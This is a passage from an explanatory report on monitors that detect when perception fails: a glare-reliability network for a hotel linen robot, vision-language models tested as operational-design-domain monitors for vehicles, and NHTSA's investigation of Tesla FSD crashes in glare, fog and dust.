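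Collisions nevertheless fell from 14 in 98 runs to one in 105, and runs with a near-collision fell from 49 to five. The study also reports that safety interventions fell from 8.0 to 1.0 per ten metres, but this comparison is less informative because the interventions were emergency stops or recovery manoeuvres for the standard method and slowdowns for the new one.

The runs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In severe glare, every run with the new system had the same miss rate and one slowdown of 3.5 seconds, because the robot repeated a 10 m approach past fixed reflective surfaces. The 105 runs are good evidence about those scenes but much weaker evidence about another building. The network's training and test recordings also came from only three indoor environments.

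The study did test new conditions by leaving the glass wall and automatic door out of training and then testing the network on them. The network became slightly worse at identifying unreliable readings, and the share of mapped obstacles that were false rose from 5.6% to 7.2%, still far below the standard method's 43.2%. This suggests that what the network learned on floors and tiles carries over to glass. But the test covered only one material and one type of camera, and the result is for false obstacles, which are less dangerous than missed ones.

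The monitor might fail together with the camera in some places because the reference depth used to label its training data comes from the same camera. The reference depth is the median of at least three readings of the same point, taken from five successive frames. The study aligned the frames using a separate laser scanner, which keeps errors in the robot's estimated position from spoiling the labels. Glare usually changes as the robot moves, so its false readings disagree with one another. But a flat mirror produces a steady image of the room that appears to lie behind the glass, so the readings can agree perfectly and all be wrong. A network trained on such labels could learn to treat the camera's false depths as correct in places like a mirrored lift lobby.

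A second gap arises when a guest puts down a bag after the robot has mapped the floor. If glare makes all readings of the bag unreliable, the robot ignores them, and its map still marks the cells where the bag sits as free. The lower speed then helps only if a better view or another sensor detects the bag in time.

The study reports that the system handles large mirrors and wet floors poorly. It also states that the results apply only to the robot and places tested and should not be taken as formal safety certification.

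### Vision-language models as ODD monitors

To detect that it has entered a flooded basement, a robot needs a monitor that recognises conditions and compares them with the ODD, because a reliability score doesn't identify those conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which accept pictures and written instructions, can do this for road vehicles without special training.

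Researchers collected ten pictures for each of 232 road conditions, including markings, weather and signs that are hard to read. GPT-4o named the correct condition in 40% of pictures when it received a plain list of all 232. The best instructions raised this share to 73% by splitting the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and asking each to reason through set criteria. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered the share to 36%.

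With the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, while the smaller Molmo-72B reached 45%. All four models found more than 90% of the common things, such as roads and standard signs, in a second dataset. That easier test alone would have made them look almost ready for use. Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a model to serve as the only monitor on board a vehicle, but consider such a model useful for work such as checking a route beforehand. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

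The main test also counted only correct detections, since each picture had a single label. It can't measure how often a model detects a condition that isn't there. In a hotel, such false detections would stop the robot needlessly.

The linen robot's maker could use such a model to check the survey photographs. If a hotel has ten relevant conditions and the model finds each with a probability of 0.73, it finds about seven on average but all ten only 4% of the time, assuming independence. A person therefore still has to check the hotel. The model was trained on different data from the vision module, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes, but on board the model would receive images through the same smeared lens. It also only names conditions, and a carpet within the ODD can still mislead the module.

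### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Cars already provide field evidence about a monitor for a hazard that engineers knew about in advance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, and it detects the road ahead with cameras alone. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in reduced visibility, which it attributed to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

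When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

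In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents. Tesla had started work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

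The driver is supposed to be an independent safeguard, but low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same moment. NHTSA adds in its July letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. A late alert makes this worse, because a car at 100 km/h covers 56 m in two seconds. The delay between the first glare and the warning therefore matters as much as whether a warning comes.

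Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, and they can't show whether FSD does worse in glare than people do. NHTSA believes other crashes may have gone unreported, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. The agency has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, a description of any conditions the monitor can't recognise, and detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A maker could have prepared most of this information before the first sale.

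The linen robot's maker would need similar records. The robot should save pictures when the monitor gives a warning and a random sample from when it doesn't, so that the records can include failures the monitor missed. It should also record the software version, the settings and the distance driven. People should check the module's labels on the sampled pictures.

The defect is still only alleged. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation from glare, but when NHTSA upgraded the case it did not know which cars had the monitor's update or when they had received it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way in October 2026, and there appears to have been no recall over the monitor by then.
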